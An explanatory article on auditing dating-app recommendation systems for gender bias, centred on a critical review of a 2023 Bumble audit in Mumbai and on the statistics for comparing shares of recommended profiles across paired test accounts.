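# Auditing dating-app recommendations for gender bias: measurement, normalisation and confounds

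## How dating apps choose profiles and how outsiders test them

On a dating app, people publish a short profile of themselves and look through the profiles of others. Swipe apps such as Tinder and Bumble show users one profile at a time instead of a full directory, and the user likes each profile or passes on it before seeing the next. Two people who like each other become a match and can exchange messages. The software that picks and orders the profiles, called a recommendation system, therefore strongly influences whom a user can meet.

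Researchers cannot inspect a dating app's software to see whether it treats people differently by gender, because the companies publish only outlines of how it works. They can instead open accounts, vary what those accounts declare, and record which profiles the app shows each one.

### From opening the app to seeing a profile

Tinder asks new users only for their current location and gender, and for their preferences on age, distance and gender. Hinge, a rival app with longer profiles, also asks for preferences on ethnicity, religion and relationship type, and lets paying subscribers add preferences on height, family plans, lifestyle habits and politics.

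These settings determine which profiles the app can show each user. Under a reciprocal filter, the app shows two people to each other only if each fits the other's stated preferences. Suppose a 24-year-old woman wants to meet men aged 23 to 30 within ten kilometres. A 27-year-old man four kilometres away fits her settings, but if his minimum age is 25, neither will see the other. Her eligible pool is everyone who remains after the app applies both sides' filters.

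Dating apps treat some stated preferences as guidance rather than as hard filters. Hinge uses ordinary preferences only to steer recommendations, but it shows two people to each other only if each meets the other's "dealbreakers". In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Bumble's Match Recommendations*, an audit of the app in Mumbai, Kalra, Varghese and colleagues (2023) noted that Bumble let users exclude profiles slightly beyond their chosen range, which implies that such profiles could otherwise appear.

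In a big city the eligible pool may hold far more people than anyone will look through, so the order in which the app ranks them strongly affects whom a user sees. Tinder calls regular use of the app the most important part of its algorithm, and it favours people who are active, and active at the same time as the user. It also considers distance, shared interests, and past Likes and "Nopes" (rejections). Tinder suggests profiles whose photos resemble ones the user has liked before, and it shows the user's own profile to more of the people who have liked similar photos.

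Hinge introduced a deep-learning recommender in 2025 that estimates whom a user might like and who is likely to like that user back. It learns from every like or match, and it may treat a quick skip as a rejection of that person and of others like them. It learns little from a user who likes too many people or hardly anyone. One simple way to combine the two estimates would be to multiply them. If A has a 0.5 chance of liking B and B has a 0.1 chance of liking A, the pair scores 0.05 and ranks below a pair whose chances are both 0.3, which scores 0.09. Hinge's public explanation gives no such rule, so this only illustrates why a profile that appeals strongly to a user can still rank low.

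The ranked profiles form a queue that keeps changing. In March 2019, Tinder said that it adjusts a user's potential matches every time someone likes or rejects that user's profile, according to Engadget's *Tinder ditches its hidden desirability scores* (2019). A researcher can control how a test account swipes but not how strangers swipe on it, so two accounts that start out identical may end up with different queues.

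### What the companies disclose and what researchers have guessed

Bumble's privacy policy lists four inputs to its matching algorithms: the user's profile information, activity on the app, whether the user has verified a photo, and the device's coordinates. The policy does not give the weight of each input. Users tell the app their gender, but an outsider cannot learn from the policy whether Bumble uses it only to apply the filters or also to rank the people who pass them.

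Hinge's public descriptions of its system have changed over time. In January 2024 a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the app combined a 62-year-old matching formula with machine learning on each user's history of likes. The description fits the procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. People on one side make offers in order of preference, and people on the other side each hold their best offer so far and reject the rest, until nobody has an offer left to make. The resulting matches are stable, meaning that no two people would both prefer each other to their partners. Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, denied in the same period that the app keeps an "attractiveness score". Hinge has not made clear in what it has published whether its 2025 system still uses any of the older formula.

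The idea of a hidden score goes back to Tinder. In January 2016 Fast Company reported that Tinder rated its users' desirability internally and called the rating an "Elo score" (recounted in SiliconANGLE's *Tinder plays cupid, only showing you people it thinks deserve your unattractiveness*, 2016). The name comes from chess, where a player's Elo rating R changes after each game to R + K(S − E). S is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is the result predicted from the two players' ratings, and K limits how far one game can move the rating. With K at 20, a player rated 1500 gains about 18 points by beating someone rated 1900 and about 5 by beating someone rated 1300. On a dating app, a like from a sought-after user would raise a profile's score more than a like from an unpopular one, and the app could then show people to others with similar scores.

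Tinder has since said that it no longer relies on Elo, which it had dropped by 2019. Kalra and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they "believe" Bumble uses an Elo score, while acknowledging that the details of the engine are not public. They based this on the 2016 reporting about Tinder, which is a different company's app. Bumble's list of inputs does not mention such a score, but it does not rule one out either. The claim is best read as a conjecture, and the comparison of what different accounts see does not depend on it.

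### How outsiders test a recommendation system

To audit a system is to give it chosen inputs repeatedly and record its outputs, in order to infer how it behaves. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, take essentially this definition from earlier work by Danaë Metaxa and colleagues. Christian Sandvig and colleagues drew up a broader classification, which Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, summarise in five forms:

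- In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself, which is possible only if someone discloses it.
- In a user survey, they ask people how they interact with the platform.
- In a scraping audit, they send the platform repeated queries and collect what comes back.
- In a sock-puppet audit, a script plays the part of a user.
- In a crowdsourced audit, researchers hire people to use the platform and report the results.

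Code inspection and surveys fall outside the narrower definition of an audit because the researcher feeds nothing into the system. Scraping suits a site with open search pages better than an app that shows profiles only to signed-in users. The remaining method is to use test accounts, which are set up for research and operated by a script or a recruited person.

Scripts let researchers control what each test account does. Lahsaini and colleagues set up six YouTube accounts to study recommendations about abortion. They gave four of them a viewing history on one theme each (feminism, anti-feminism, medicine, conspiracy theories) and left two blank. The bots then followed recommendations and collected 11,174 distinct videos. The researchers concluded that viewing history made no substantial difference to the type of video YouTube recommended. Liu and colleagues had each of their bots watch 40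 videos on an assigned topic and then try one method of getting rid of that topic. As a baseline, one group of bots only refreshed the homepage in this second phase. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average.

Experiments with real users are more realistic but give researchers less control. Liu and colleagues compare their work with an earlier experiment by Ricks and McCrosky, who gave YouTube users a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button. The sample was large and the behaviour was genuine, but participants could also watch similar videos or press YouTube's own buttons in between, and either could have made the effect of the extension's button harder to isolate.

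TikTok's main feed resembles a swipe app because it serves one item at a time for the user to like or skip. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) automated a TikTok account with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward which actions work. Their program got TikTok to serve twice as much negative mental-health content as in a control run. They also note that details given at sign-up, such as age, gender and location, can affect what a platform recommends. Studies of gender bias usually isolate the effect of gender with paired accounts, which are two test accounts identical in everything except declared gender.

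Dating apps are harder to audit than video platforms because the person behind a profile may see the test account, like it and expect an answer. That person's reaction can feed back into the ranking, and the deception raises questions of consent, which Kalra and colleagues took to their institute's ethics board. Bumble requires a phone number and in some cases a photo or identity check, which makes it difficult to run large numbers of scripted accounts. Photo verification is also an input to matching, so it becomes a confound if only one account in a test pair is verified. Unless the user opts out, Bumble also rearranges a profile's photos according to data such as which ones people look at longest, so two profiles with the same pictures may show different ones first.

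### Three things that "gender bias" can mean

In audits, gender bias most often means a gap in whom the app shows to a user. Suppose two accounts differ only in declared gender, and women make up 12 of the first 100 profiles shown to one but only 5 of the first 100 shown to the other. Testers can measure this gap directly with paired accounts because they can see the profiles each account is shown. The gap alone doesn't identify its cause, which could be how the app ranks profiles or who was eligible to be shown.

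Bias can also mean a gap in how often the app shows a user to other people. The account holder can see very little of this. Likes received are a poor substitute for views, since they depend on other users' tastes as well as on how many of them saw the profile. Hinge describes one setting, unrelated to gender, that reduces how widely a user is shown. If a user answers "prefer not to say" on a topic such as family plans or drinking, the app stops showing that user to anyone who has a dealbreaker on it. A fully reciprocal filter ensures that if A can appear to B, B can appear to A, but it doesn't ensure that the app ranks them equally. The app can put B at the top of A's queue and A two-hundredth in B's, and a researcher who records only A's screen can't detect the difference.

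Finally, an app can handle a declared gender wrongly. Kalra and colleagues report that Bumble let people pick from a long list of gender identities but then required non-binary users to appear in either men's or women's searches, a choice that fits agender or bigender people badly. The bisexual women and the non-binary person they interviewed also reported seeing male profiles when they had filtered for women only. The interviewees attributed this to men registering as women in the hope of getting more matches. If so, the filter worked as designed on false information, and the remedy would be to check what users declare. Counting profiles may not reveal these problems, because two accounts could receive the same mix of men and women even if the app records the wrong gender for one of their owners.

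### How Bumble has changed since 2023

For over a decade, Bumble's signature rule was that in a match between a woman and a man, the woman had to send the first message. The company dropped the rule on August 11, 2026. Either person can now write first, and the recipient has 72 hours to reply instead of 24, according to ABC News' *What to know about Bumble's 'women-first' messaging changes* (2026). The rule applied only after two people had matched, so dropping it does not directly change the queue of profiles. It may change the queue indirectly, because Bumble's matching algorithms take activity on the app into account, and the company reported that in its tests the rate of two-way chats rose more than twice as much for women as for men.

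Bumble is also changing its matching system. In its second-quarter results, *Total Revenue Decreased 15% to $211 Million* (2026), Wolfe Herd said the company was completing a move to a new technical platform and "transforming our matching algorithms". Bumble did not explain in the release how the new algorithms differ. The Bumble app had about 2.08 million paying users that quarter, down from 2.5 million a year earlier. Paying users are only part of the membership, but a change in who uses the app would change which profiles any account sees, even under the old algorithms.

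Bumble's leadership and ownership are also changing. Wolfe Herd, who had stepped down in 2023, returned as chief executive in March 2025, and in October 2026 Bumble agreed to a $1.3 billion takeover by Ithaca Holdings that will take it off the stock market. According to KSL's *Bumble swipes right on $1.3 billion go-private deal*, a Reuters report, Ithaca's co-founders, Ravi Gupta and John Hegeman, are to run the company jointly afterwards, and Bumble has been testing an AI matchmaking assistant for people tired of swiping. The 2023 Mumbai figures therefore describe an earlier version of the app, and a researcher who repeated the audit now would be testing a product that is still being rebuilt.

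## The Bumble audit in Mumbai

In December 2023, Kalra and three colleagues at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad presented a small audit of Bumble at a workshop on technology and global development. They wanted to know whether Bumble recommends different people to non-binary users, whose gender is not exclusively male or female, than to men and women. They described the paper as research in progress and knew of no earlier work on matching algorithms that covered the gender spectrum among young Indians.

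The first author, Ritvik Kalra, extended the project the following June in a master's thesis, *Exploring Gender Disparities in Dating Applications* (2024). The thesis added a repeat of the audit on Bumble's mobile app, a test of statistical significance and a larger set of interviews.

### Five people and ten accounts

The team recruited five current or former Bumble users aged 18 to 24: two men, two women and one non-binary person. Each participant set up two profiles of themselves that differed only in gender. A man, for instance, ran one account as a man and another as non-binary. The researchers chose Mumbai for its large urban population and because they expected its users to be tech-savvy and to have varied dating preferences.

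Bumble's web version made non-binary users appear in searches as either men or women. Kalra therefore calls a non-binary account a "non-binary man" if it appeared as a man and a "non-binary woman" if it appeared as a woman. These terms describe account settings and differ from the identities of the same name in Bumble's guide to its gender options, which users can pick to describe themselves more exactly.

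The audit therefore compared men's accounts with non-binary men's accounts, and women's accounts with non-binary women's. No participant ran the same profile once as a man and once as a woman, so the study has no paired comparison between those two genders. The researchers also left out Bumble's more specific identities. They counted 31 of these, which would have required 465 pairwise comparisons.

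Participants swiped through the profiles Bumble showed them and noted what each one displayed: age, gender, work, education, location, hometown, height, activity level, star sign, drinking, smoking, and preferences about children and relationships. Users choose which of these details to fill in and, according to Bumble's guide, can also hide their gender. Kalra and colleagues don't explain how participants classified users who hid it.

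Neither the paper nor the thesis says how many profiles each account went through, on what dates, or whether a participant used both accounts at once or one after the other. They also don't describe how participants decided whom to like. That could matter a good deal, because Bumble's matching takes account of activity on the app, and a participant who liked many women on one account and few on the other might have changed the later recommendations. Kalra argues that because the profiles were identical apart from gender, any difference in the results could be attributed directly to gender. That follows only if the participants also used the two accounts in the same way.

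Readers can't tell which group averages include the non-binary participant's accounts. In the 2023 paper, one account in every pair lists its gender as man or woman and the other as non-binary, but the researchers don't say whether this participant chose man or woman. The thesis describes one account with the participant's own gender and one "non-binary counterpart", which would make both of this person's accounts non-binary.

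### The compatibility grid and the prediction of parity

To judge whether Bumble treated the paired accounts differently, the researchers needed to predict what they would see if it treated them the same. They began with a "compatibility grid", a table that sorts people by gender (male, non-binary or female) and by attraction (gynephilic people are attracted to women, androphilic people to men, and bisexual people to both). Each pairing has a tick if the two types of people could be attracted to each other and a red background if they could not. A gynephilic man and an androphilic woman are compatible, and so are two gynephilic women. A gynephilic man and a gynephilic woman are not, because only the man could be attracted to the other person.

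Kalra based the grid on interviews and published research about sexual attraction, including work with Samoan participants. The grid describes who might want to meet whom, not how Bumble's software works. In effect, it is a reciprocal filter on gender alone, without the age and distance limits a real app would add.

The researchers derived their prediction from Bumble's search rule. Suppose a man wants to meet women. Bumble can show him only women who are looking for men. If he opens a second account as non-binary and chooses to appear in searches as a man, the same women should be able to see that account too. The researchers reason that the two accounts are "seeking the same group of people", so women should make up the same proportion of the profiles shown to each. The same argument applies to a woman and her non-binary counterpart, and to accounts open to everyone, as long as both accounts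 in the pair have the same setting.

In the thesis, Kalra calls this standard "demographic parity", meaning that two groups should receive the same distribution of outcomes. The outcome here is the gender of each profile that Bumble shows. The prediction depends on the two accounts having the same eligible pool. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because according to Bumble's guide, people can choose to see men, women, non-binary people, any two of these, or everyone.

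### What Bumble showed the accounts

Participants swiped on 2,589 profiles across all the accounts. Men made up 88.12% of the profiles, women 9.92% and non-binary people 1.96%. Applied to the total, those percentages come to roughly 2,281 men, 257 women and 51 non-binary people. If the women were spread evenly over ten accounts, each account would have seen about 26.

Some accounts went through more profiles than others, so Kalra and colleagues compared shares instead of raw counts. For each account, they divided the number of profiles of each gender by the total number shown to get that gender's shown share. They then averaged these shares across participants with the same declared gender to describe what a typical user of that gender would see. There were only five participants, so each average covers a few accounts at most.

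The researchers report that, on average, the number of women displayed for male profiles was "9.1% higher" than for non-binary male profiles, and female profiles "were shown 6.8% more men" than non-binary female ones. The wording could mean percentage points or relative increases, which would be gaps of very different sizes. The researchers charted the shares for each type of account but give only the differences in the text.

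In both comparisons, Bumble showed the non-binary accounts fewer people of the other binary gender. Kalra and colleagues don't say who took their place. A non-binary man's account that received fewer women must have received a larger share of men, non-binary people or both, and each would mean something different for the user. It also isn't obvious that each gap left the non-binary user worse off. Several women interviewed for the same project complained that Bumble showed them too many men, and someone with that complaint might prefer the non-binary woman's queue.

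The paper doesn't report which genders each account was set to show, although the prediction of parity requires the setting to be the same within each pair. Most of the accounts were probably open to everyone, or at least to both men and women. The two male participants ran four accounts between them. If all four had been set to show only women, and every account had gone through a similar number of profiles, women would have made up around 40% of the total, but they made up less than 10%. Kalra and colleagues also write that Bumble showed women more often to men than to women, which suggests that both sets of accounts received both genders.

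The researchers attribute the large overall majority of men to Bumble's mostly male membership, but their evidence for this is the same 88.12%, which comes from the profiles the app showed them. Without a separate figure for Bumble's users in Mumbai, the audit can't separate the effect of a mostly male membership from that of a system that shows men more often. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the distribution "cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone". In the thesis, Kalra goes further and treats the tendency to show men to women, and women to men, as a sign of potential bias in Bumble's recommendations. Ordinary differences in whom people want to meet could produce the same tendency.

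### The repeat on the mobile app

After the first round, Bumble updated its mobile app so that non-binary users no longer had to appear as either a man or a woman. Kalra repeated the comparison on the updated app. The men's account received 6.0% more profiles of women than its non-binary counterpart did, and the women's account received 4.5% more profiles of men.

| Comparison | Web version | Mobile app |
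|---|---|---|
| Women shown to men's accounts, compared with their non-binary counterparts | 9.1% more | 6.0% more |
| Men shown to women's accounts, compared with their non-binary counterparts | 6.8% more | 4.5% more |

Both gaps were in the same direction as before but about a third smaller. Kalra interprets them as closely mirroring the earlier results and concludes that the pattern persisted through the update. The thesis doesn't report how many profiles the mobile figures are based on or whether the same people took part, so it is hard to tell whether the gaps really shrank or just differed by chance.

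The update also weakened the reason for expecting parity. On the web version, a non-binary man's account appeared in the same searches as a man's, so the researchers could argue that both accounts should draw on the same people. Once the app stopped requiring non-binary users to choose a search category, their accounts might have been visible to a different set of users. For example, a person who wants to see only men may no longer see a non-binary man's account, and if the filter is reciprocal, that account would no longer see that person either. The thesis doesn't make a new prediction for the mobile app or explain what distinguished a non-binary man's account from a non-binary woman's after this change.

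The gap persisted after Bumble removed the forced choice between men's and women's searches, which suggests that the forced choice was not the sole cause. This inference would be stronger if Kalra had run the web and mobile versions side by side, because Bumble may have changed other things in the meantime.

Kalra also applied a chi-squared test of independence, a standard method for checking whether two ways of classifying the same items are related. Here each item is a profile shown to an account, classified by the type of account (man, non-binary man, woman or non-binary woman) and by the gender of the person in the profile. The test adds up (O − E)²/E over every combination of account type and profile gender, where O is the number of profiles observed in that combination and E is the number expected if the two classifications were unrelated. A larger total means that the observed counts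 are further from the expected ones.

The test gave a p-value of 0.039, meaning that a total at least this large would occur about 3.9% of the time if account type had no bearing on the gender of the profiles shown and the test's assumptions held. Kalra calls the differences statistically significant by the common 5% cut-off. That conclusion depends on treating every profile as an independent observation, although all of them came from a handful of accounts.

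The thesis gives no table of counts or chi-squared value, and it doesn't specify whether the data came from the web version, the mobile app or both. Kalra describes testing men against non-binary men and women against non-binary women, but reports only one p-value. If that p-value comes from a single table of all four account types, it may partly reflect the undisputed difference between men's and women's queues. Readers would need a separate result for each pair to know whether declaring oneself non-binary was associated with a change.

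### What users said in interviews

For the 2023 paper, the researchers interviewed four people aged about 19 to 24: two bisexual women, one bisexual man and one bisexual non-binary person. They sought out bisexual users because they expected such users to choose Bumble's option to see everyone. The thesis lists ten interviewees: three cisgender men, two bisexual men, three cisgender women, one bisexual woman and one bisexual non-binary person. (A cisgender person's gender matches the sex recorded at birth.) Because the thesis lists only one bisexual woman, its ten interviewees can't include all four from the paper unless Kalra reclassified someone.

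The thesis describes video interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, which Kalra recorded, transcribed and searched for common themes. A survey first asked Bumble users how satisfied they were and how fair they found their recommendations. Kalra then interviewed respondents who reported "particularly insightful or unique experiences", such as perceived bias. This is a reasonable way to learn what can go wrong on the app, but it can't show how often problems occur. The survey might have helped with that, but the thesis doesn't report its results or how many people answered.

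The most persistent complaint was about men who list themselves as women. One interviewee, Subject A, called the practice "like an epidemic" and reported seeing more men than women even with the "everyone" setting off. Subject A said these men claimed to be looking for women. Subject A also thought the problem was easier to miss with the setting on, because so many of the profiles belonged to men anyway.

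This complaint affects the audit's own numbers. If participants recorded the gender listed on a profile, they counted men listed as women as women, so some of the 9.92% may have been men. Most of the test accounts were probably also open to everyone, which would have made them poorly suited to detecting the problem, for the reason Subject A gave.

Interviewees also complained about the ages of the men they were shown. One had set a maximum of 23 and still saw many middle-aged men. Most of those interviewed in 2023 felt that the men they saw did not match what they were looking for, even with Bumble's option to exclude near misses switched on. Another interviewee said it was creepy to get a "Potential Match Missed" notice after rejecting a man of 30 or 40. Participants noted the age of the people they saw, so the audit could have tested the complaint about age by counting the profiles outside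 each account's age range. Neither the paper nor the thesis includes such a count.

The 2023 paper reports a different experience among bisexual men, who saw more men than women but did not find the difference too large. Kalra and colleagues say this agrees with their finding that Bumble showed men more to women, and women more to men. The support is weak, because their list of interviewees for that paper contains only one bisexual man.

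For some women, wanting to use Bumble at all depended partly on the number of men. Interviewees described taking breaks from the app. Subject A felt less safe meeting a man from a dating profile than meeting a woman, and suggested that the app could balance men and women according to how often a user had liked each, or use separate recommendation algorithms for the two. Another interviewee's priority was stopping men from registering as women.

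Kalra presents the interviews and the profile counts as complementary, and both show a large majority of men. But the interviews offer little support for the audit's main finding, that non-binary accounts received a different mix of profiles from otherwise identical accounts, because an interviewee with a single account has nothing to compare it with. Seven of the ten remarks quoted in the interview analysis come from Subject A, and Kalra doesn't identify which subject was the non-binary interviewee.

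### What the authors concluded

At the end of their 2023 paper, Kalra and colleagues report "potential biases" and leave two questions open: why Bumble doesn't select profiles in line with their compatibility grid, if it doesn't, and what explains the disparity if it does. But they also write in the conclusion that Bumble's algorithm has picked up biases already present in the data it learned from. Biased training data is one possible explanation for the gap, but the audit recorded only which profiles appeared, so it contains no evidence about the data Bumble used to train its system.

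They also argue that Bumble's developers, designers and operators have a moral obligation to reduce bias and make the app work for people of all genders. An algorithm has no intentions, they write, but people design, run and use the system around it. They recommend training the system on more diverse data.

Kalra states the findings more strongly in the thesis, whose summary refers to "significant biases" and to "a marked reduction in the visibility and accessibility of suitable matches" for non-binary users. The audit measured the proportions of men, women and non-binary people in each queue, but not how many of them would have suited the user or liked the user back. Kalra also writes that the algorithm limits the visibility of non-binary people on the platform, but the test accounts recorded which profiles Bumble showed them, not how often it showed their own profiles to others. The small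 share of non-binary people in the queues doesn't show that the algorithm limits their visibility either, since the study has no figure for how many non-binary people in Mumbai use the app.

In the thesis, Kalra recommends that dating apps disclose more about how they choose matches, audit their algorithms regularly and give users ways to report problems. Kalra also calls for laws that would let people opt out of some algorithmic decisions or appeal against them. These proposals don't depend heavily on the exact size of the gap. Regular audits with access to Bumble's own records could answer several questions the Mumbai study left unanswered.

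Kalra acknowledges in the thesis that the sample was small, the study covered one city, the algorithm was closed to inspection and the results describe a particular moment. Kalra also printed two peer reviews of the 2023 paper, both of which gave it a "weak accept". Both reviewers wanted more discussion of other possible causes of the disparities, including users' behaviour and biases, and asked the authors to check their use of fictitious profiles against established research standards.

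## Turning counts into comparable shares

Suppose a tester counts 40 women among 400 profiles on one dating-app account and 30 among 100 on another. The first account has the higher count, but women made up only 10% of its profiles, compared with 30% on the second. A raw count depends on how many profiles the tester swiped through as well as on whom the app showed.

This is why the Mumbai researchers compared shares, which Kalra says in the thesis avoid skew from "variable user activity or algorithmic output differences". Removing differences in user activity makes sense, but differences in the app's output are what the audit was looking for. If Bumble ran out of profiles to show a non-binary account after 100 but gave a man's account more than 400, the non-binary user would be worse off, and the shares would not reveal it. Auditors should therefore publish each account's total alongside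 its shares.

### Averaging over accounts

With n women among N profiles, an account's shown share of women is n/N. The average that Kalra and colleagues took over the M accounts with the same declared gender was unweighted:

mean share = (n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … + n_M/N_M) / M

They could instead have put all the profiles from those accounts together and divided once:

pooled share = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_M) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_M)

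If the two accounts above declared the same gender, the mean share of women is (10% + 30%)/2 = 20%, but the pooled share is 70/500 = 14%. The mean weights both accounts equally, while pooling weights every profile equally and so counts the account with 400 profiles four times as much as the one with 100.

Medical statisticians face the same choice when a trial assigns whole clusters of people, such as hospitals or schools, to a treatment. In *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024) distinguish an average that weights every participant equally from one that weights every cluster equally. For a difference in means, the two averages differ only if the treatment effect varies with cluster size. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of guidelines for such trials, gives an example with two clusters of 10 people, where the effect is 5, and two clusters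 of 100, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 when individuals are weighted equally and 3 when clusters are.

In an audit, the accounts are the clusters and the profiles are the participants. The mean share estimates what a typical account holder sees, so it suits the question of whether declared gender changes a user's queue. The pooled share suits questions about the profiles as a whole, such as what fraction of all profile displays showed women. Heavy users should count for more in that calculation because they receive more of the displays.

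Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. For example, person A might see 30% women on both of his accounts and person B 10% on both of his. A swipes 300 profiles as a man and 100 as non-binary, while B swipes 100 as a man and 300 as non-binary. The pooled share is 100/400 = 25% for the men's accounts and 60/400 = 15% for the non-binary ones, although neither person's queue changed with declared gender. Averaging the two people's shares gives 20% for both account types. The Mumbai procedure avoids this error, but it gives a share based on 20 profiles as much weight as one based on 500.

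The audit's overall figures may also be means. Kalra and colleagues describe them as a "mean percentage", and no whole number of men out of 2,589 profiles rounds to 88.12%, since 2,281 would be 88.10% and 2,282 would be 88.14%. A rounding error could also explain the mismatch. If the figures are means, readers can't use them to recover the exact number of men, women and non-binary people.

### Percentage points and per cent

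The Mumbai audit's "9.1% higher" figure for women on men's accounts could mean a rise of 9.1 percentage points or a relative rise of 9.1%, and the two give very different shares. Suppose women made up 10% of the profiles on the non-binary accounts. Their share on the men's accounts would then be 19.1% under the first reading and 10.91% under the second. The ten accounts went through an average of about 260 profiles each. Out of 260 profiles, 26 would be women on a non-binary account, compared with about 50 or about 28 on a man's account, depending on the reading.

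The ambiguity hardly affects the other comparison, in which women's accounts received 6.8% more men, because the baseline share of men was already 88%. An increase of 6.8 percentage points gives 94.8%, and a relative increase of 6.8% gives 94.0%.

The 9.1% figure seems more likely to be in percentage points, since the researchers had charted the percentages and the obvious next step was to subtract one bar from another. They don't say they did this, so anyone who quotes the figure should mention that its unit is uncertain.

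### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

Auditors can compare two shares by their difference or their ratio. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of research on recruitment software, lists the difference as "demographic disparity" and the ratio as "disparate impact". Statisticians also use the odds ratio. If women's share is s, the odds that a profile belongs to a woman are s/(1 − s), and the odds ratio divides one account's odds by the other's.

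The following examples leave out non-binary profiles to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Women's share on accounts A and B | Difference | Ratio of women's shares | Odds ratio for women | Ratio of men's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5 points | 2 | 2.01 | 0.995 |
| 10% and 5% | 5 points | 2 | 2.11 | 0.95 |
| 50% and 25% | 25 points | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

Account A has twice account B's share of women in every row, but in the top row that means one extra woman in 200 profiles, which few users would notice. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of shares when women are rare and moves away from it as they become more common. In the bottom row, a reader who mistook the odds ratio for the ratio of shares would think A's share was three times B's.

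The ratio also depends on which gender the auditor reports. If women make up 10% of account A's recommendations and 5% of account B's, A's share of women is double B's, but its share of men is only about 5% lower, so a writer could make the same result sound large or small. Switching genders only reverses the sign of the difference between the shares and inverts the odds ratio.

Differences are also easier to average. Suppose one person's two accounts show 20% and 10% women, and another person's both show 4%. The differences are 10 and 0 points, so their mean is 5, which is also the difference between the mean shares (12% − 7%). The ratios are 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.5, but the ratio of the mean shares is 1.71. The odds ratio for combined rates can differ from the odds ratio within each cluster, even when every cluster has the same one. In another example from the *CRT-Estimands Framework*,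 the event rates with and without treatment are 90% and 50% in one cluster and 50% and 10% in the other. The odds ratio is 9 within each cluster but 5.4 for the combined rates of 70% and 30%, while the difference is 40 points in all three cases. When Kahan and colleagues reanalysed a published trial, its odds ratio ranged from 1.38 to 1.83 depending on which average they estimated.

For a small audit in which one gender is rare, the difference in percentage points is probably the best main figure, as long as the auditor reports both shares so readers can calculate the ratio. Non-binary people made up about 2% of the profiles in Mumbai, or roughly five per account. One more non-binary profile would raise an account's count by a fifth but its share by only 0.4 percentage points.

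### One gender's gain is another's loss

The shares of men, women and non-binary people recommended to an account add up to 100%. If women's share falls by 9 points, the other two shares must rise by a combined 9 points. An auditor who reports that an account received "fewer women" and "more men" may therefore be describing the same change twice.

The share of women can fall even when their number stays the same. An account that receives 20 women and 80 men has a share of 20%. If the app adds another 100 men to the queue, the share drops to 10%, although all 20 women are still there. The user has to swipe further to find them, which is a drawback, but the app has not withheld anyone. The totals help to distinguish this case from one in which the app shows fewer women.

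### Comparing a share with the eligible pool

A queue with 10% women would be unsurprising if women made up 10% of the people the account could be shown, but odd if they made up half. Auditors can allow for this by dividing women's share of the profiles shown by their share of this eligible pool. A ratio of 1 means women appeared in proportion to their numbers, and a ratio of 0.5 means they appeared half as often as their numbers would suggest. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) uses the same ratio, which it calls "skew", for the top k results of a ranked list and treats values close to 1 as ideal.

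In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) of LinkedIn took the logarithm of the ratio, so that ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally far from zero. In their example, men are 40% of qualified candidates (32,000 of 80,000) but only 20% of the top 100 results. The ratio is 0.5 and its natural logarithm is −0.69. (The paper prints −0.3, the base-10 logarithm.) The formula needs an adjustment when a group is missing from the results, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. This could easily happen to non-binary people in a short queue.

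Dividing women's share of the profiles shown by their share of the eligible pool matters when paired accounts have different pools. If the pools are the same, the division doesn't change the ratio between the accounts, because the pool share cancels. Suppose women make up 15% of the profiles shown to a man's account and 6% of those shown to the paired non-binary account. If women are also 15% of the first account's pool and 6% of the second's, the result is 1 for both accounts. The gap then comes from who was eligible, which other users' settings can affect, rather than from the ranking.

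Proportional representation is also only one possible target. Geyik and colleagues allow a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment to set the desired share instead of the pool. A ratio of 1 would not satisfy a bisexual user who wants to see men and women equally often on an app where nearly everyone is a man.

### Estimating the pool from outside

Only the company knows the actual pool. An auditor can't use the mix of profiles in the audit's own data instead, because the overall ratio for women in Mumbai would then be 9.92% divided by 9.92%, which is 1 no matter how the app ranks people.

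Audience figures offer an independent estimate. According to Ofcom's *Appy Valentines*, a release from the UK communications regulator, 61% of the adults who visited dating services on Valentine's Day were men and 39% were women. Research Live's *Divides in online behaviour between women and men, Ofcom says* reports that men are "significantly more likely" than women to visit dating sites, "65% vs 35%". These percentages almost certainly describe how visitors divide between the sexes, not the share of each sex that visits. Tinder, the most popular service, reached only 1.9 million adults in the month that Ofcom cites, which is hard to reconcile with 65% of British men visiting dating sites.

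Surveys have a different weakness because they may reach one gender more than the other. Statista's *Usage share of dating apps in India 2020, by gender* (2020) reports a September 2020 online survey that asked 22,510 men and 10,047 women in India whether they used mobile dating apps. Statista's *Leading dating apps in India 2020, by gender* (2020) reports which apps 8,568 men and 3,889 women said they used or had used, based on answers collected over the same dates. Men were 69% of both groups. If the smaller group consists of the dating-app users in the larger one, 38% of the men and 39% of the women had used an app. The 69% would then mainly reflect whom the survey reached, and users would be split about evenly in a population with equal numbers of men and women.

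This uncertainty greatly affects the ratio to the pool. A shown share of 9.92% would give a ratio of 0.32 if women were 31% of the Mumbai pool, as in the survey, but 0.20 if they were half of it. Neither pool estimate is specific to people on Bumble in Mumbai in 2023 who met the accounts' age limits and were looking for someone like the account holder, so both are too crude to show that the app withheld women's profiles.

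An auditor could try to observe a whole pool by setting narrow limits on age and distance and swiping until the app has nobody left to show. The shares for the complete queue would then equal the pool shares, and only the order could favour one gender. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) makes the equivalent point about a search engine for résumés, where a ranking is more likely to count as fair the more results a user sees, and always does if the user sees them all. The auditor could compare, say, the first 50 profiles with the complete list. On a live app this would be approximate, because people join and leave during the audit and some apps show profiles slightly outside the user's limits.

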